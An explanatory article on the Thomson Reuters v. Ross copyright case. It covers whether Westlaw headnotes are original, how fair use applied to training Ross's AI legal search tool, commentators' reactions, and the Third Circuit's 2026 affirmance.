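# Reactions to Judge Bibas's Thomson Reuters v. Ross ruling on AI training and fair use

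## What the court decided and who responded

In 2020 Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued the start-up Ross Intelligence for copyright infringement over the data Ross used to train a legal search tool. On 11 February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short editorial summaries of points of law. He rejected Ross's defence of fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Bibas normally sits on the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, but heard this case as a visiting trial judge in Delaware. Ross's appeal therefore went to three of Bibas's colleagues, who affirmed the ruling on 29 September 2026.

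### From headnote to search result

Anyone may copy the text of a US court opinion, but Westlaw can charge for the material its editors add. This includes headnotes, each of which summarises one point of law in an opinion and appears above it on the screen. The appeals court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), describes the editors' rules for headnotes: keep to 800 characters where possible, generally follow the court's own language, and make each one understandable without the opinion. Editors file every headnote in the Key Number System, Westlaw's index of legal topics. Readers can click a headnote to go to the matching passage. Bibas explained in his first opinion in the case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence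 Inc* (2023), that clicking the key number brings up other cases that make the same point.

Ross grew out of a competition in which three computer science students at the University of Toronto used IBM's Watson system to answer legal questions. They wanted lawyers to be able to type a question in ordinary English instead of a string of keywords. Training the software required many legal questions paired with good and bad answers. Ross asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then bought about 25,000 training memos from a contractor, LegalEase Solutions.

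Each memo began with a legal question, and the drafters used thousands of headnotes to write those questions. LegalEase gave them a guide that explained how to do this and told them not to paste headnotes in directly. The real questions and headnotes are under seal, so Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH and West Publishing Corp. v. Ross Intelligence*, made up an example from a famous Supreme Court opinion on originality. His example headnote defines originality in one sentence, and the memo question is the same sentence with "Does" at the front and a question mark at the end. The Supreme Court's own sentence makes the same point but is longer and worded somewhat differently.

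The drafter placed four to six passages from court opinions under the question and graded them. A "great" passage answered the question completely, a "good" one mostly, a "topical" one somewhat, and an "irrelevant" one not at all. Every memo needed at least one passage of each grade. According to Montgomery-Reeves, the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had already linked to the headnote. So Ross frequently got both the wording of the question and the right answer from Westlaw.

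Ross then converted the memos into a form that software could process. Its lawyer told the court that Ross used 80% of them for the initial training and 20% to check the result. The program learned from the grades which kinds of passage answer which kinds of question well. When a customer typed a question, the tool searched a bank of roughly ten million opinions and returned passages from them. It did not write new text or show the customer any headnotes.

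In its request for permission to appeal, ROSS Intelligence (2025) said it had used 0.076% of Westlaw's more than 28 million headnotes. That is a little over 21,000, close to the total that Thomson Reuters accused it of copying and almost ten times the number Bibas ruled on.

### What Bibas decided, and what he left for trial

Thomson Reuters's full claim covered 21,787 headnotes, the editorial decisions in 500 opinions, and the Key Number System. It asked for summary judgment on only two batches of headnotes, one of 5,367 and the other of 2,830. Summary judgment is a ruling without trial, which a judge may give only when no reasonable jury could see the facts differently.

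Thomson Reuters had a stronger case on the smaller batch because Ross's own expert, Barbara Frederiksen-Cross, had examined it. She reported that the memo questions closely resembled the headnotes, and that the headnotes differed significantly from the underlying opinions. Bibas treated this as a concession of copying, then compared the questions, headnotes and opinions himself, one by one. He ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 headnotes, only those where the question tracked the headnote very closely and did not track the opinion. He gave no judgment on any headnote that quoted an opinion verbatim, because a matching question could have come from either source.

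Outsiders cannot check his count because the list of 2,243 is in a sealed appendix. Goldman raised this problem on the day of the decision in *Some Comments on Today's Thomson Reuters v. Ross Copyright Ruling*.

The larger batch went to trial. Thomson Reuters had argued that Ross gave those 5,367 headnotes away by leaving them off a list of near-quotations from opinions. Bibas answered that the omission proved nothing about whether the memo questions had copied them. A jury would also have to decide:

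- the rest of the smaller batch and of the other headnotes in the claim;
- whether Ross had used the Key Number System, and how;
- how much Ross had drawn on the 500 edited opinions;
- which of the 2,243 headnotes still had a valid copyright.

Even the headline number is provisional because of the last item. The expert had put 3,384 headnotes in the smaller batch, and the parties disputed whether valid registrations still covered 554 of them. Bibas considered all 3,384 and made his judgment depend on the jury's findings about their copyrights.

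Ross's remaining hope was fair use, on which it carried the burden of proof. Congress wrote four factors into the copyright statute for courts to weigh. FindLaw's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH and West Publishing Corp. v. Ross Intelligence* reproduces the full text of the opinion, in which Bibas split the factors evenly:

| Factor | What the judge asks | Winner in 2025 | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
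| 1. Purpose and character of the use | Is it commercial? Is it transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or different character? | Thomson Reuters | Ross used the headnotes to build a rival research tool |
| 2. Nature of the original work | How creative is it? | Ross | Writing a headnote takes less creativity than writing a novel |
| 3. Amount taken | How much did the copier take, and how much of it reached the public? | Ross | Ross's customers saw no headnotes |
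| 4. Effect on the market | Does the use harm actual or potential sales and licences? | Thomson Reuters | Ross meant to replace Westlaw, and did not disprove harm to a potential market in training data |

The tie did not help Ross, because Bibas gave the fourth factor the most weight and the second the least. Goldman objected to that weighting. He thinks the second factor matters a great deal when the copied work is close to fact, because it gives later users freedom to copy.

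Much of the commentary correctly called the decision a reversal, but Ross had not won the earlier round. In 2023 Bibas largely denied both sides' motions and sent the main questions to a jury. At that time he thought that a headnote's originality depended on how much its wording overlapped with the judicial opinion's, and that Ross might have built a new kind of research platform, which would have helped it on the first and fourth fair-use factors. With a trial set for August 2024, he reviewed the material again, postponed the trial and asked both sides to argue the motions again. In 2025 he withdrew the fair-use part of his earlier opinion and decided originality and fair use himself. He also let in 1,623 headnotes that he had excluded in 2023 because Thomson Reuters had not listed them in time.

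Judge Bibas opened the new opinion by writing that "a wise man knows when he is wrong". The law firm Baker Botts called the result a near-complete turnabout. Ross complained in its petition that the judge had changed his position days before trial.

### Who responded, and what they had at stake

Thomson Reuters had the clearest stake in the ruling. Westlaw's editorial content sets it apart from free collections of the same opinions, and the company has also used headnotes to train its own AI search feature, WestSearch Plus. After Ross filed its appeal, a company spokesperson told Law360 that this content "cannot be used without our consent".

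Other copyright owners, including news publishers and record labels, cared about the case because it might affect their own pending lawsuits against AI companies. The Copyright Alliance is an advocacy group for copyright owners, who earn money from licences that a broad fair-use rule would make unnecessary. Law360 listed Ross's appeal among its copyright cases to watch in 2026.

Legal scholars supplied most of the detailed criticism. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University published six objections within hours. Matthew Sag of Emory University, who has long written on copyright and the computer analysis of text, responded equally quickly. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Sag (2025) thought that the judge had confused the first fair use factor with the fourth, and added that the decision might even help the makers of generative AI, which produces new text or images.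 A few days later, the copyright scholar William Patry (2025), in *Westlaw and AI*, called inapt a comparison between headnotes and sculpture on which Bibas had relied.

Not all academics opposed the ruling. When the case reached the appeals court, fifteen professors filed a brief supporting Thomson Reuters (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025, *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors*). Critics had published first, on blogs that reporters read, and Goldman's post began as comments for a journalist.

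At least one writers' group objected to the ruling. Authors Alliance, a non-profit for writers who want their work to reach as many people as possible, generally favours a broad reading of fair use. It criticised Bibas's decision in 2025 and his Third Circuit colleagues' decision to affirm it in 2026. Its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) is subtitled "The Court Gets Merger Wrong and Does a Disservice to Fair Use". Merger is the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways.

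Several organisations that copy works to preserve them or make them available to the public also backed Ross. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a digital-rights group, filed a brief jointly with two library associations, the Internet Archive, Public Knowledge and Public.Resource.Org, which puts legal materials online for free. Libraries and archives rely on fair use in their daily work. Public.Resource.Org was probably more concerned about access to the law itself. The technology lawyer Heather Meeker shared that concern. In *Thomson Reuters Wins a Victory Against Both AI and Public Access*, Meeker (2025) described Thomson Reuters as shoring up its "putative rights in public domain legal texts", and she later filed her own brief.

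Commercial support for Ross came from smaller companies in its own trade, which joined the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025). They build on the same public court opinions as Westlaw, so broad copyright protection for headnotes could expose them to similar suits. The large AI developers OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were relying on fair use in their own cases, so it suited them to treat the ruling as one about a search engine that competed with its source. Bibas made that easier by noting that only non-generative AI was before him.

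Practising lawyers had clients on both sides and mostly wanted to know how broadly the decision would apply. The client note *Copying Westlaw Headnotes to Train AI Legal Search Competitor Is Not Fair*, published on Mondaq, predicted that the decision might matter most for fact-like works with thin copyright protection, and that its unusual facts could largely limit it to such works.

### The first headlines

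Reuters, which belongs to Thomson Reuters, reported the decision as the first US ruling on fair use in AI copyright litigation. Insurance Journal ran the story as *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright 'Fair Use' Ruling* (2025). It described Ross as a former competitor that had copied content to build a competing platform, which is close to the basis for Bibas's decision. On the same day, the trade site LawNext's *Federal Judge Rules Legal Research Startup ROSS Infringed Westlaw's Copyrights* (2025) put the number of headnotes at 2,243.

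Bloomberg's legal coverage widened from the dispute to the AI industry within a day. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Rejects Fair-Use Defense in Westlaw AI Copyright Suit* (2025) covered only the parties and the fair-use factors. Its follow-up, *AI Fair-Use Ruling Lays First Marker as OpenAI, Meta Cases Loom* (2025), presented the decision as a first glimpse of how judges would weigh the defence in dozens of other suits, but noted that Ross's tool was not generative.

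Some lawyers' headlines went further than the opinion. In the full title of *Court*, a post on the LexBlog network, Meckes (2025) wrote that training a model on copyrighted data "Is Not Fair Use as a Matter of Law". Jenner & Block's client alert, *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not*, had a similarly general title, although its text listed what remained for trial. Bibas rejected only one company's defence, for a tool that competed with the owner of the copied text and generated no text of its own. He was also sitting as a trial judge, so his ruling binds no other court. A reader who saw only the headlines could easily have thought that the ruling had partly decided the cases against OpenAI and Meta.

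### The appeal

Bibas put the trial on hold and sent the Third Circuit two questions, one on originality and one on fair use. Judges Restrepo, Montgomery-Reeves and Bove heard argument on 11 June 2026. The Third Circuit's transcript (2026) shows that Ross's lawyer opened by asking for reversal under a fair-use decision the court had issued in April. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Hammer Ross Over Westlaw Rivalry in AI Copyright Case* (2026) described sceptical questioning about Ross's competition with Westlaw. The panel affirmed on 29 September, but its reasoning was still under seal the next day, when Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reported the ruling. In the opinion, Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Within days Ross said that it would go to the Supreme Court, according to PayAuthors'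 *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026). It first sought rehearing, after obtaining an extension to 3 November, according to PayAuthors' *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing* (2026). Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* quoted Ross telling the full court that the panel had "asked the wrong question" at every turn. The court denied the petition on 2 December, as Faisal's *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (2026) reported, and Ross's lawyer Yaira Dubin confirmed that the company will petition the Supreme Court.

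## Whether headnotes are original enough to be protected

Ross could have infringed only if Thomson Reuters had a valid copyright in the headnotes, and American copyright covers only original works. The Supreme Court set the test for originality in 1991 in *Feist*, a dispute over copied telephone listings. The author must have created the work without copying it from someone else and put at least a little creativity into it. The Court called the required level of creativity "extremely low", but hard work does not count towards it.

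Copyright covers only the way someone expresses facts, ideas and rules of law, so anyone may use the facts, ideas and rules themselves. Anyone may teach the *Feist* test, for example, but a textbook author can own the paragraph that explains it. The merger doctrine withholds protection when an idea can be worded in only one or a few ways, because owning every workable wording of a rule would amount to owning the rule.

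### The block of marble

Bibas started from *Banks v. Manchester*, an 1888 Supreme Court decision under which nobody can own the text of a judicial opinion. He reasoned that an editor can add something creative by distilling, synthesising or explaining part of an opinion, and that a very small addition is enough for copyright. He concluded that each headnote is a separate work with its own copyright.

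Headnotes that quote the court word for word were the hard case for this argument. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Bibas (2025) compared writing them to sculpting. A sculptor who chooses what to cut from a block of marble has a copyright in the finished statue, even though nobody has one in the raw block. An editor similarly cuts away most of an opinion, so Bibas thought that even a verbatim headnote is original because it is "a carefully chosen fraction of the whole".

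Goldman found the comparison to a sculptor wholly unpersuasive because people who summarise court opinions lack a sculptor's wide freedom of expression. In its appeal brief, quoted by Law360, Ross attacked the same reasoning, complaining that Bibas had treated a sentence as free to copy inside an opinion but copyrightable once someone isolates it.

The comparison to a sculptor is also weak because a block of marble contains no statue until the sculptor carves one, whereas a judge has already written the sentence that a verbatim headnote repeats. The editor contributes only the choice of sentence. Bibas wrote that this choice expresses "the editor's idea about what the important point of law" is, but copyright does not cover ideas.

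Bibas also argued, less controversially, that a collection can be original in how its contents are selected and arranged, even if nobody owns the individual items. Goldman accepts that Thomson Reuters may have this kind of copyright in its headnotes as a whole, but he is not sure that Ross copied the selection or arrangement. Authors Alliance's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, published soon after the ruling, questions whether even the collection is original, because editors select headnotes to represent the law and not to be creative. It adds that taking unprotected items from a protected collection is not infringement. The copyright in individual headnotes therefore matters a great deal, because without it Thomson Reuters would have had to show that Ross took the selection or arrangement as well as the sentences.

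### How many ways there are to state a rule

Goldman's main objection was that a headnote's writer tries to be as faithful to the opinion as possible, often in only a sentence or two. He argued that two editors working separately on the same passage would therefore produce much the same headnote, and that most of the room for creativity would come from being less accurate. He concluded that single headnotes either are not original enough to be protected or lose their protection through merger.

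Bibas rejected the merger defence with one sentence of reasoning, that there are many ways to express points of law from judicial opinions. The law firm Mintz (2025) said he reached this conclusion summarily, and Goldman thought the defence deserved far more attention. Bibas came closest to elaborating when he rejected a related defence, which covers stock elements that a type of work can hardly avoid. He wrote there that nothing about an opinion requires anyone to slim it down to Thomson Reuters's headnotes.

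Authors Alliance replied that, in deciding whether merger applies, Bibas should have counted only the reasonable and natural wordings, especially where a rule depends on precise terms of art. It argued that almost any statement can be reworded with "some verbal acrobatics", so merger would never apply if every possible wording counted. It also questioned whether anyone needs the incentive of copyright to restate facts briefly.

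This is the better account of merger, because a rule about "only a few ways" to express an idea would be useless if awkward paraphrases counted. But it does not settle how many natural wordings a typical headnote has. Goldman's prediction that independent editors would converge on similar wording could be tested by comparing different publishers' headnotes for the same opinions, but he offered no such comparison.

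Thomson Reuters argued that its editors make many creative choices. *Thomson Reuters Tells Appeals Court*, a report on its brief, lists them: how to phrase a point, how many headnotes to write, which facts or concepts to include, which passages to link and where to file each headnote in the Key Number System. According to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*, the company also pointed out that the US Copyright Office registers its material.

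Of these choices, only the phrasing and the selection of facts or concepts bear on whether a single headnote is original, which is what Goldman disputes. The number of headnotes, their links and their place in the index are features of the collection, and he already accepts that the collection is copyrighted.

At the appeal hearing in June 2026, Ross's lawyer Davies stressed that Westlaw tells its editors to track the court's language closely, and argued that "trivial" departures are not original. MLex reported that Judge Montgomery-Reeves responded with examples in which editors had condensed long passages into short statements of principle. Those examples are harder for Ross because an editor who shortens several paragraphs has to decide what to leave out and how to join the rest.

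Some of Ross's supporters focused on fair use rather than originality. A fair use defense can succeed even if every headnote is original. In *A couple of Third Circuit amicus briefs*, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2025) described the brief she filed with Sag, Edward Lee, Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Sprigman as "arguing that training is fair use".

### Private control of the law

Authors Alliance also worried that protecting headnotes would harm public discussion. If the first person to summarise an opinion naturally and briefly gained exclusive rights in the summary, later writers would have to avoid the clearest wording. Jessica Frank (2025) wrote for the Free Law Project, which joined a brief by legal technology companies, that the case would affect whether new research tools could compete fairly and make the law more accessible.

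Several briefs for Ross quoted the Supreme Court's statement that "no one can own the law", as Practice Source's *ROSS is Boss Says Amicus Filing* noted. The statement comes from *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), which concerned the annotations in Georgia's official code. Public.Resource.Org, which won that case, was one of the groups behind the Electronic Frontier Foundation's brief.

Thomson Reuters's brief relied on the same decision, quoting a passage in which the Court recognised "the reporter's copyright interest in explanatory materials including headnotes". The two quotations are compatible because the Court's reasoning depended on who the author was. It treated Georgia's annotations as the legislature's work, and lawmakers and judges cannot own what they write in their official roles. That rule does not cover Westlaw's editors, who work for a private company.

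The American National Standards Institute (2025) and other standards bodies argued in a brief supporting Thomson Reuters that the rule against owning official texts does not apply to privately written works. They had their own stake in the question because governments often adopt private technical standards into law.

That interest became more pressing in April 2026, when the Third Circuit held that an online platform, UpCodes, was likely to win on fair use after copying privately written standards that building codes had incorporated, as Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026) reported. Later that month, the court gave Ross and Thomson Reuters 14 days to explain, in no more than seven pages each, what the ruling meant for their appeal. The ruling was of limited help to Ross on originality because it concerned fair use. The situations also differ because a builder may have to obey a standard once it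 is part of a building code, but nobody has to obey a headnote, and the underlying opinion is free to read.

Bibas had similarly said that the public has a right to the opinions but not to Thomson Reuters's "parsing of the law". Copyright also leaves people free to write the same sentence independently, but lawyers could find it difficult to prove that they did. Bibas treated access to Westlaw, combined with wording closer to the headnote than to the opinion, as strong evidence of copying, and many American lawyers use Westlaw.

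### The Third Circuit's narrower ruling

On appeal, Ross no longer disputed that its contractors had copied headnotes, but argued that the headnotes were not protected and that the copying was fair. The panel rejected both arguments. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that the undisputed evidence showed "a creative spark" in the material. She did not decide whether the Key Number System was original, because Ross had never challenged that in its briefs.

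According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, by the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), the court reasoned that somebody had to decide which points of law mattered and how to word them. The panel did not decide whether Bibas was right about verbatim headnotes, because none of the 2,243 headnotes was a word-for-word copy.

The decision also meant that the merger defense failed for all 2,243 headnotes. Dave Hansen of Authors Alliance responded in a post three days later, and wrote in a caption that he hoped no more judges would get the doctrine "spectacularly wrong".

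### Three headnotes compared

The three examples here are invented, because the real headnotes are largely under seal, and all of them concern *Feist*.

In the simplest case, an editor copies the Supreme Court's sentence defining originality word for word as a headnote. The critics are right about this case, because the editor has written nothing and anyone who copies the headnote takes only words that were already free to use. Choosing that sentence may count towards a copyright in the whole collection, but it is hard to see what the editor owns in the sentence itself. The question could still come up at trial, because Bibas did not rule on headnotes of this kind.

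The made-up headnote in Bibas's opinion closely paraphrases a sentence from the Supreme Court. The Court wrote that a work must be "independently created by the author (as opposed to copied from other works)" and have "at least some minimal degree of creativity". The headnote omits "by the author", the words in brackets and "at least", and opens with "Originality, for copyright purposes". Fourteen of its 18 words appear in the Court's sentence in the same order, and the other four are "originality", "for", "purposes" and "has".

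The merger argument is strong here. The rule has two parts, each with a standard legal phrase, and an accurate editor would probably keep both phrases and make only minor changes to the rest. Such changes still allow a judge to detect copying. A training question that contains "for copyright purposes", for example, probably came from the headnote and not the opinion. But these changes can identify the source without being creative, so proof that Ross copied a headnote does not show that the headnote was original.

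Suppose the editor synthesises the opinion in new words: "A telephone company that lists every subscriber alphabetically has made no creative choice, so a rival may copy the listings however much they cost to compile." This combines the facts, the rule and the Court's refusal to reward effort. Another editor could write, "Effort alone earns no copyright, and a complete alphabetical directory shows nothing more." Both are accurate, but they share little wording and emphasise different things. Goldman's claim that accuracy leaves almost no room for variation therefore fails for headnotes of this kind, as does the merger defence.

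The ruling is therefore easiest to defend if most of the 2,243 headnotes were syntheses. Some evidence suggests they were. Ross's own expert said the headnotes in this batch differed significantly from the opinions, and Montgomery-Reeves had seen examples of long passages cut down to short ones. But Authors Alliance found verbatim copying with some basic paraphrase in the evidence that wasn't redacted, and Bibas illustrated the dispute with a close paraphrase. The sealed list would show how many of the headnotes were syntheses.

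Even a valid copyright in a short factual summary may give only limited protection. Before the appeal, Anna Chauvet, a partner at the law firm Finnegan, said in the firm's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2025* (2025) that the Third Circuit might find headnotes copyrightable but still consider their protection "thin", meaning that only a very close copy would infringe. Ross had asked Bibas to require that the questions be virtually identical to the headnotes, as the Ninth Circuit does for such works. Bibas declined to adopt that test but said he had applied the idea behind it, requiring more similarity where a work has less protected expression.

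Ross might have lost even under the stricter test if the actual questions followed the headnotes as closely as the one in Bibas's example. Thin protection would be more helpful to someone who reads a headnote and restates its point in their own words.

### The second fair-use factor

The limited creativity of headnotes also bears on the second fair-use factor, the nature of the copied work. Goldman objects to how little weight Bibas gave this factor, and his objection follows from his own view of originality. If a court sets the originality standard so low that nearly factual sentences meet it, people need "breathing room" to copy those sentences, and the second factor can provide it.

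Bibas only briefly explained why he gave this factor little weight, and his balancing of the factors took four sentences. He quoted a 2015 appeals court ruling on Google Books that said this factor "has rarely played a significant role" in fair-use disputes. He also cited the Supreme Court's statement that market effect is the most important factor. Goldman had reason to object, because the factor's usually minor role does not explain why it should matter little for works that are barely original.

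Still, factual content alone does not make copying fair. In 1985, the Supreme Court rejected a magazine's fair use defense for copying about 300 words from President Ford's memoirs, though the fact that the book was still unpublished counted against the magazine. Goldman would need to show that the factual character of headnotes outweighs Ross's use of them to compete with Westlaw.

According to Brinsa, the panel on appeal thought the second factor favoured Ross only slightly, because the headnotes were published and largely factual. It also disagreed with Bibas on the third factor, finding that Ross had taken more than it needed. That left three factors against Ross and one weakly in its favour, so the second factor could no longer break a tie.

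## Whether training the search tool was a transformative use

Because the courts held that the headnotes were protected, Ross needed a good reason for having copied them. Courts examine that reason under the first fair-use factor. A copier's strongest argument is that its use was transformative, meaning it had a further purpose or a different character from the original.

Ross relied heavily on the fact that its copying was intermediate, meaning that it copied headnotes while building a product whose output did not contain them. Intermediate copying describes the stage at which a copy existed, while transformative use describes why someone made it, though lawyers often argue the two together. A parody can be transformative even though its audience hears recognisable parts of the original song. A company that copies a rival's manual to write a competing one may never show anyone the copy,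 yet its manual serves the same purpose. The absence of headnotes from Ross's search results therefore could not decide the first factor alone, and the two sides disagreed about how much it should count.

### Comparing one purpose with another

Bibas took his test from *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision. Andy Warhol had made portraits of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and decades later his foundation licensed one of them to a magazine. The Court held that the first factor favoured Goldsmith despite Warhol's new style, because both pictures were portraits that magazines could use to illustrate stories about Prince. If two works serve the same or very similar purposes and the copier's use is commercial, the copier will probably lose this factor unless it has some other justification.

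Ross admitted that its use was commercial, and both parties agreed that they were competitors. Ross's tool received a legal question and returned court opinions. Bibas thought this resembled how Westlaw uses headnotes and key numbers to return a list of cases. He wrote that the first fair use factor "looks simple" at first glance.

The question was harder because Ross had turned the headnotes into numerical data about relationships among legal words, and courts had excused intermediate copying before. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a games company copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), another company copied PlayStation code while writing software to play PlayStation games on a personal computer. Both companies won on fair use. Google also won on fair use in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), after it copied part of the Java programming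 language so that programmers could use familiar commands on Android phones.

Bibas had relied on *Sega* and *Sony* in 2023 when he left this factor to a jury. In 2025 he set the software cases aside for two reasons. They concerned computer code, which almost always serves a functional purpose, whereas Ross had copied prose. The companies in those cases also had to copy the code to reach the ideas in it or to make programs work together.

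Sag doubted the first reason because it isn't clear why software should matter here. *Google v. Oracle* also fits poorly among the intermediate-copying cases, since the code that Google copied went into Android itself. Bibas's argument from necessity is stronger, because Ross could have read the opinions and written its own questions.

### What the software took from the headnotes

The best argument for Ross is that its software learned which passages answer which questions, and nobody can own those facts. Ross trained the program on thousands of these pairings, and it then answered questions on subjects that the training headnotes did not cover. According to the Third Circuit's *Transcript from the audio recording of the oral argument* (2026), Ross's lawyer Mark Davies told the judges that a tiny fraction of Westlaw's headnotes had been enough to train the program because it "learned the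 semantic relationships in the legal context".

Copyright scholars call this a non-expressive use, meaning that a machine processes a work but nobody receives the author's expression. Sag named three rulings that had allowed such uses. In *iParadigms*, a plagiarism checker stored students' essays to compare later essays with them. In *HathiTrust*, university libraries scanned books to make them searchable, and in the Google Books case Google did the same and displayed short extracts. Bibas cited the Google Books ruling on other factors but discussed none of the three when he considered transformation. Sag saw no obvious way to distinguish Ross's training from these uses, except that Ross competed directly with the owner of the copied text. He thought that competition belonged under the fourth factor.

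Authors Alliance cited two cases to show that intermediate copying can be fair use outside software. *Sundeman v. Seajay* (1998) supports the point well. An appeals court excused a society that had copied an entire unpublished manuscript for a scholar, who then wrote about it and quoted only short passages. But that use was scholarship, which is very different from a commercial search engine. The other case, *BellSouth v. Donnelley*, concerned a company that used a rival's yellow pages to compile its own directory. Authors Alliance called it a fair-use victory, but the 1991 decision it cited went against the copier. The full appeals court reversed that decision in 1993 because the copier had not taken anything original, so the case offers little guidance on fair use.

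Authors Alliance (2025) argued in its appeal brief that a distinct purpose should favor fair use under the first factor even where the two users have similar business purposes. Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers to help them understand an opinion, while Ross used them to create practice questions for training its search tool. Both companies wanted lawyers' subscriptions, but on this view they still used the text for different purposes. *Sony v. Connectix* supports the argument, because the court found Connectix's software modestly transformative even though it let people play PlayStation games without buying a PlayStation.

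Authors Alliance also accused Bibas of inconsistency. On the third factor he counted only what reached the public, and no headnotes did, but on the first he held the private copies against Ross. This objection is less persuasive because the two factors concern different issues. A company can keep every copy private and still have made the copies to replace the original.

### The replies for Thomson Reuters

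Ross had argued that its product was entirely new. Thomson Reuters' *Appellee's Briefing Regarding American Society for Testing and Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) replied that *Warhol* makes the purpose of the use decisive, and that a new product can serve an existing purpose. It argued that both companies used headnotes for the same broad purpose, helping researchers find and understand the law, and for the same narrower one, training a search algorithm.

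The narrower comparison is a good answer to Authors Alliance because it removes the contrast between reading headnotes and training on them. But the comparison depends on a fact the parties disputed. Bibas wrote only that Thomson Reuters had "possibly" used headnotes to improve its search tool. At the hearing, Davies said Westlaw's WestSearch Plus used them only to reach other headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves nevertheless stated in her opinion that Thomson Reuters had trained WestSearch Plus on them.

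Davies had more trouble with the broad comparison between Ross's product and Westlaw. Judge Bove asked him several times how the product differed from what happens "when I log into Westlaw in the morning". Davies said the tool worked very differently internally, took questions in natural language and answered only in quotations from opinions, so it could not invent anything. But he accepted that for a user who wants to find a case, "at some level, they're the same".

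He also conceded, when Montgomery-Reeves asked, that Ross could have written its questions from the opinions themselves. According to Thomson Reuters, Ross's own expert had already admitted that Ross did not need Westlaw's content.

Sag had called Bibas's treatment of necessity "undercooked", because almost any copying looks necessary if you describe its purpose narrowly enough. Google needed to copy Java to make things easy for Java programmers, but not to make a smartphone, since other smartphones worked without it. This is a fair criticism of necessity as a general test, but it does not help Ross, because no sensible description of Ross's purpose made the headnotes indispensable. By contrast, copying was indispensable in the three rulings on Sag's list. A plagiarism checker cannot compare essays it does not have, and a library cannot make a book's full text searchable without copying it.

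Whether copying was necessary matters most when the two uses have similar purposes. If a court treated teaching software and informing lawyers as distinct purposes, Ross would have needed much less justification for its choice of material. Much therefore depends on how broadly a judge describes a purpose, and *Warhol* gives no formula for that.

### Bibas's limit, and the California rulings

Bibas's ruling concerned only non-generative AI, but rights holders soon used it against generative AI. Within a day, music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics had cited it in their case. AI developers replied that Bibas had expressly excluded their technology. They argued that their models learn from text to write new text, while Ross's tool found existing text for Westlaw's own customers.

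As Sag complained, Bibas never explained why the distinction between generative and non-generative AI should matter. A developer of generative AI can argue that producing new text gives the use a different character. But a generative system can also produce text that replaces a work it was trained on, whereas Ross's tool could not replace an individual headnote.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that training generative AI on books was highly transformative. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over the use of their books to train Anthropic's Claude models. Judge William Alsup compared the training to a person reading books to learn to write. The authors did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books. Alsup treated Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books as a separate use, which he did not excuse. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*,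 Judge Vince Chhabria reasoned that people read the authors' books for entertainment or education, whereas Meta had used them to build a system that could write many kinds of text and perform many other tasks. He ruled for Meta, but thought market harm could defeat the fair use defence in other cases.

Ross tried to use these decisions to support its case. Its opening appeal brief called its own use "spectacularly transformative", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025). At the hearing, Davies said that other trial courts had called such training "spectacularly transformational" and "highly transformational", evidently referring to *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. But in a passage of *Bartz* that Thomson Reuters quoted to the Third Circuit, Alsup wrote that Ross had used one system for finding court opinions to create a competing one, and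 that this "was not transformative."

*Bartz* and *Kadrey* are compatible with the result in *Ross*. All three judges compared the purpose of the original with the purpose of the finished system, and those purposes differ far more for a novel and a general-purpose chatbot than for two legal search tools.

### A building-code case that both sides claimed

The Third Circuit's most recent guidance came from *ASTM v. UpCodes*, its April 2026 ruling on the technical standards in building codes. ASTM, which develops such standards, asked the trial judge to make UpCodes, a for-profit company, stop putting them online for free while the case continued. The judge refused, and the Third Circuit upheld the refusal without finally deciding whether the copying was fair use.

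The court found UpCodes's use transformative, even though UpCodes left the text unchanged and showed all of it to the public, because it had "the distinct objective of making the law freely accessible", as quoted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026). ASTM publishes standards to promote good technical practice. UpCodes published only the editions that had become law, even when newer ones existed. That selection was good evidence that its purpose differed from ASTM's.

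Ross and Thomson Reuters both told the court that this decision supported them, as LawNext's *Each side claims the same recent ruling supports its position* (2026) reported. ROSS Intelligence (2026) read the decision as encouraging "an innovator to copy available legal standards when building a new research platform", but headnotes are not binding, unlike the standards in a building code.

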